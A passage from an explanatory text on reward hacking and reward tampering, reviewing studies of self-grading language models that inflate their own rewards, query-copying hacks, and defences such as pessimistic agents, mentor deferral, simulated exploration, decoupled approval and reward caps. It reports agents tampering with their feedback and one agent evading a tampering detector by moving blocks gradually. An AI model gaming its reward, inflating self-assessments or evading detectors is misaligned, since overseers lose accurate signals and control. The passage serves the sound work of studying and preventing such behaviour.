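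Suppose the reward model predicts a rating of 0.70 for a familiar kind of answer, give or take 0.05, and 0.60 for an unfamiliar kind, give or take 0.30. An optimistic method compares the upper ends of these ranges, 0.75 and 0.90, and tries the unfamiliar kind. If people then rate those answers at 0.40, training on their labels reduces the reward model's uncertainty, and the method returns to the familiar kind after a few bad answers. If nobody labels them, the optimistic estimate stays at 0.90 and training keeps pushing the language model towards worse answers. The agent that kept returning to a coin whose reward it couldn't see made the same mistake. A pessimistic method compares the lower ends, 0.65 and 0.30, and stays with the familiar kind.

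Even without optimism, choosing the answer with the highest predicted rating tends to select an overrated one. Among 100 equally good answers whose predicted ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top-rated one is overrated by about 0.25 on average. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it is overrated by about 0.75. Optimism steers the model towards answers whose predicted ratings have larger errors. This is reward gaming, as with the Atari agents trained against a frozen reward model.

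Fresh labels correct only the errors that people notice. If an answer persuades its readers but is wrong, their labels confirm the high rating.

### Hacks within easy reach

Training can find a hack without any special exploration if the model already produces it in its ordinary output. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles. The reward came from an outside check of the answer in the first condition. The second condition was the same, except that the model also graded itself, with no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward. They trained the models for 500 rounds using a simple algorithm with no exploration bonus.

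When one of the models was rewarded with its own grades, it soon earned about 0.95 on summaries, while their measured quality stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, quality was about 0.20. Self-grades on summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. This overconfidence also made high grades common from the start and easy to reinforce. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 when self-grades set the reward and close to zero or negative when they didn't, so the incentive accounts for nearly all of the inflation there.

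The models could inflate their self-grades in one step, so an exploration bonus could hardly have helped them find this hack sooner. One model also learned while hacking, and still got about 75 percent of arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a less direct hack in a toy project. A model with 2 billion weights rated each of its answers from 0 to 9, and the program used the rating as the answer's reward. The rating itself earned reward only for being a valid number, so training didn't directly teach the model to rate generously. In some runs, the model instead learned to write answers that praised themselves, for example as worth "a full Band 10/10". All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the trained models behaved very differently. Chance differences in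 early samples are a likely reason, and they would make it hard to predict from one run which hack the model will find in the next.

Exploration can also move a model away from an easy hack. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries, with a reward based on how well a search engine ranked the results. Models often settled on copying the original query. The search engine already handled most queries well, and even a sensible rewrite could lower the score. Wang and colleagues call this copying reward hacking. To force exploration, they changed the instructions to encourage new rewrites, then added a penalty of 0.02 for an exact copy. The table shows the results on one set of questions, where the original queries scored 0.663.

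| Training setup | Share of queries the model changed | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to keep the query if no better one is found | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Instructions that encourage new rewrites | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 99.8% | 0.692 |

The new instructions produced all the gain. The penalty removed nearly all the remaining copies but slightly lowered the score, probably because some original queries were already the best available.

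This is weak evidence for novelty bonuses. The old instructions told the model to keep a query it couldn't improve, so some of the copying simply followed instructions. The penalty also applied to one output the researchers had already identified as a problem, whereas a novelty bonus has to work without anyone knowing which hack to expect.

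## Ways to explore without reaching the reward channel

An optimistic agent heads for a distant switch because it assumes that anything it has not tried may be excellent. Designers can reverse that assumption, let someone else explore, or move the exploration into a simulator. They can also let the agent explore as before but change what it learns when it interferes with its reward.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

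*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces optimism with pessimism. Its agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each from experience. At every step it takes models from the list, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It rates each plan by the lowest value any of these models predicts for it, and follows the plan with the highest rating.

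In the earlier card and camera example, carrying on as normal was worth 60, while holding up the card was worth 100 if the reward depended on the camera and 59.4 if it depended on the box. A pessimistic agent compares 60 with 59.4 and leaves the camera alone. But with β = 0.95, it stops considering the box explanation once the camera explanation has a probability above 95 percent, and then it holds up the card.

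Cohen and Hutter prove a general version for any event that has never happened. One possible model matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Until then, any observation that counts against this model counts equally against the true one. If β is high enough, the agent always includes this model among those it considers, so any plan that causes the event has a rating of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks a mentor, who may be a person or a program that the designers trust.

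The designers don't need to anticipate the event, but the agent's list must include models complex enough to detect it. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the gloomy model. If w is 1 in 100,000, keeping this risk below 1 percent requires a β of at least 99.99999 percent. The theorem covers only first occurrences, so if the mentor ever alters the reward channel, the agent may do the same.

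A pessimistic agent would learn little on its own, so it sometimes hands control to the mentor. To decide when, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if that amount exceeds the value of its own best plan by more than a random margin. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, the agent's plan is worth 0.5, the mentor's is worth 0.7, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent then has a 10 percent chance of deferring.

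Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent deferring to its mentor tends to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It can also do better. For example, if choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor picks between them at random with equal probability, the agent comes to choose heads more than half the time.

The proofs give no limit on how long any of this takes, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple lists of models. Cohen and Hutter ran no experiments, but they cite a 2003 study in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

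### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that an agent certain to become optimal must try everything, also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns a probability to each possible environment and to each rule the mentor might be following. It calculates how much these probabilities would change, on average, if the mentor acted for one step, two steps and so on. The larger the expected change, the more likely Mentee is to defer to the mentor. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, Mentee defers less and less, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

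Alternatively, the agent could act while the mentor vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions because it is long and unfamiliar, but may still fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins it.

Mentee was tested in a gridworld of 100 squares. Some squares had dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times in four. Others were traps, and an agent that entered one received −30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 percent of steps, which reduced its reward somewhat because the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser.

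The mentor makes only Mentee's exploration safe. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward, so it would hold up the card in front of the camera as soon as the test looked worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken prediction could still lead Mentee to choose an action that destroys it. A pessimistic agent is also cautious when it chooses its own actions.

### Exploring in a simulator

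Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, move the search for informative behaviour out of the real environment. Their method, ReQueST, has four stages:

1. A program acts at random in the environment and trains a model that predicts what each action will do.
2. The program uses this model to invent short sequences of behaviour.
3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several networks learn to predict the labels. The program then invents new sequences, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied.
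4. The agent plans its actions using the model and the predicted labels.

The program looks for sequences on which the networks disagree and for sequences unlike any the person has already labelled. An exploring agent could receive a bonus for disagreement or novelty, but here they only determine which sequences the person is asked to label. The program also looks for sequences with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal reward hacking, and for those with the lowest, which provide examples of danger.

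In one test, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the final test. Agents that had learned rewards only from behaviour in the training environment never succeeded, and 75 percent of them ended up in the trap. No agent trained with ReQueST ended up there. Early in training, the networks wrongly predicted high rewards in a corner beyond the goal. The sequences with the highest predicted reward led to that corner, so the simulated user labelled it neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could exploit it.

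That user was a program that applied the true reward function. The researchers also wrote the motion model for this task by hand and allowed invented sequences to jump from the start to any point on the map. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods. It did outperform them in a car-racing game where the starting conditions also stayed the same, using a model learned from random driving.

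A simulator can show tampering only if its model can predict the effects of tampering. Random behaviour on the six-step side path would almost never include pressing the switch, so a model trained on it would have no basis for predicting what the switch does. The first stage also takes place in the real environment, where random actions may do harm. Reddy and colleagues suggest training the model on safe demonstrations instead, but those would contain even less evidence about tampering.

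Curious agents that test games don't depend on a learned model, because they explore a copy of the actual software. Gordillo and colleagues trained agents that found faults nobody had planted in a physics engine. A developer could run a curious agent on a disposable copy of a reward channel, repair whatever it exploited, and then train the real agent with a method that explores less. A strong attraction to the unknown is useful in the copy. But a search that finds nothing proves little, since two searches of the same hockey game found different exploits. The copy must also match the original closely, including any connections through which an agent could reach the reward channel.

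### Asking about an action the agent did not take

An agent can also come across its reward channel without learning to interfere with it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train agents on approval, a score for how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and uses the score to train only on the action it asked about.

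Suppose an agent works 90 percent of the time and tampers 10 percent. Working deserves a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. If the agent asks about the action it takes, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, so tampering inflates one score in ten whichever action it asks about. Working then scores 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average and tampering scores 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so working still leads by 1, as it would without tampering.

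Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering adds the same amount to every answer, the average change to the policy is the same as it would be with untampered scores. They regard this assumption as too strong for many real settings, since some actions might inflate only their own scores. If tampering added 10 only to answers about tampering, the average score for tampering would be ten times the probability that the agent tampers. This would exceed the score of 1 for working once the agent tampered more than 10 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method still works while such actions are rare. If so, a novelty bonus could undermine the method by repeatedly drawing the agent back to the reward channel.

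The method was tested in REALab, a simulated world where agents can push the blocks that carry their feedback. The agent had to collect small apples, each worth a reward of 1, then open a door to reach a large apple worth 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector reports tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
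| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| PPO, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| PPO, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, sent directly to the agent | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so its 6 percent is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. PPO with decoupled approval matched that rate.

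Replacing reward with approval accounted for most of the improvement. An agent trained on approval considers only the score for its next action, so it has no reason to go to the blocks to tamper later. These agents still tampered when their usual route passed a block. On the side path, such an agent would learn to walk towards the switch only if the evaluator approved of the steps leading there.

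The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not been trained on. But the agent trained with the penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

Decoupled approval requires an evaluator who can judge the long-term value of any action, including actions the agent did not take. In the experiment, the evaluator was a network trained on the true reward, so the results don't show whether people could make these judgments. The results also average only two runs per method, although tampering rates varied little between runs except under ordinary reinforcement learning.

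### Discounting uncertain rewards

A confidence-bound agent raises its estimate of an action when it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers it instead. The agent scores each action by

μ / (1 + λ(α·σₘ + β·σₕ))

Here μ is the action's average estimated value across several learners, σₘ is the disagreement among those learners, and σₕ is the disagreement among people rating the reward. The designer sets the weights λ, α and β (this β is unrelated to the threshold for pessimism). With the main settings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the score is μ/(1 + σₘ + σₕ). An action with an estimated value of 10 and total disagreement of 1.5 scores 4, while one with a value of 6 and total disagreement of 0.2 scores 5. The agent chooses the second, whereas an optimistic agent would prefer the first.

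In a gridworld with three traps that gave misleadingly high rewards, the method cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes by 93.6 percent, from about 4,290 to 274. But the agent's reward averaged only 1.23 per episode, while walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8, so it seems to have avoided the traps without reliably doing the task. Singha also reports only 10 trap visits for the same grid size in another comparison, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

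The raters were simulated, and one gave much noisier ratings at traps than elsewhere, which helped the agent identify the traps. This noise can't explain the whole effect, because in a smaller grid, discounting only for disagreement among the learners reduced trap visits from about 16 to 4.

The protection against reward tampering may be temporary. If pressing a switch always gives a reward of 10, the learners will agree about that reward after enough presses, and the discount will disappear unless the raters keep disagreeing. The method also makes training two to three times as expensive, and Singha warns that it may suppress useful exploration.

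### Restricting bonuses and capping rewards

A simpler change is to give the novelty bonus only in states the designers have approved. An agent that got no bonus beyond the start of the six-step side path would reach the switch no faster than an epsilon-greedy agent. The restriction does little if the switch is one step away, and designers can exclude only the routes they know about.

Cohen and colleagues describe two existing ways to limit exploration. One lets the agent take only actions after which it can probably return to its current state, and the other allows only actions that probably lead to states similar to those it has seen. The first rule would not protect the switch, because the agent returns to the start after every press. The second would help only if the states near the switch looked unfamiliar.

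Designers can also cap rewards in the learning algorithm, so that any reward above a limit is treated as equal to that limit. Setting R-max's assumed maximum to the task's own reward makes the agent stop exploring early, but without a cap it can still learn from a larger reward that it finds by chance. On the six-step side path with γ = 0.9, any cap below about 7.9 would make the route to the switch worth less than the task.

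If the agent could stand at the switch and press it continually, the cap would have to be no higher than the task reward of 1. A cap of 1 removes the incentive to tamper only if the task already gives the maximum reward. If the box always displays 0.6, the agent can still gain 0.4 per step by holding up the card. The cap also has to be somewhere the agent can't alter it, and it makes the agent indifferent to legitimate results that are better than the designers expected.

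### The good options that caution misses

Suppose the sixth action on the side path led to a legitimate reward of 10 instead of a switch. Until someone tries that action, the agent's experience is the same in both cases. A method that keeps the agent from trying the switch will therefore also keep it from the legitimate reward, unless the agent learns from a mentor, a simulator or a tester where the action leads.

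Cohen and colleagues know of no agent for general environments with a stronger guarantee than eventually matching its mentor, apart from agents that must try everything. Cohen and Hutter still expect a pessimistic agent to outperform people on many tasks. People often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain, and an agent with a β of 0.99 could exploit those patterns. Such an agent would make better use of what is already familiar, but it would not try an option that neither it nor its mentor had reason to trust.

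Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not their neck. Meanwhile, the child learns which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. To apply this approach to reward tampering, designers would need a training environment where they could reverse any change to the reward channel and discard whatever the agent had learned from it.
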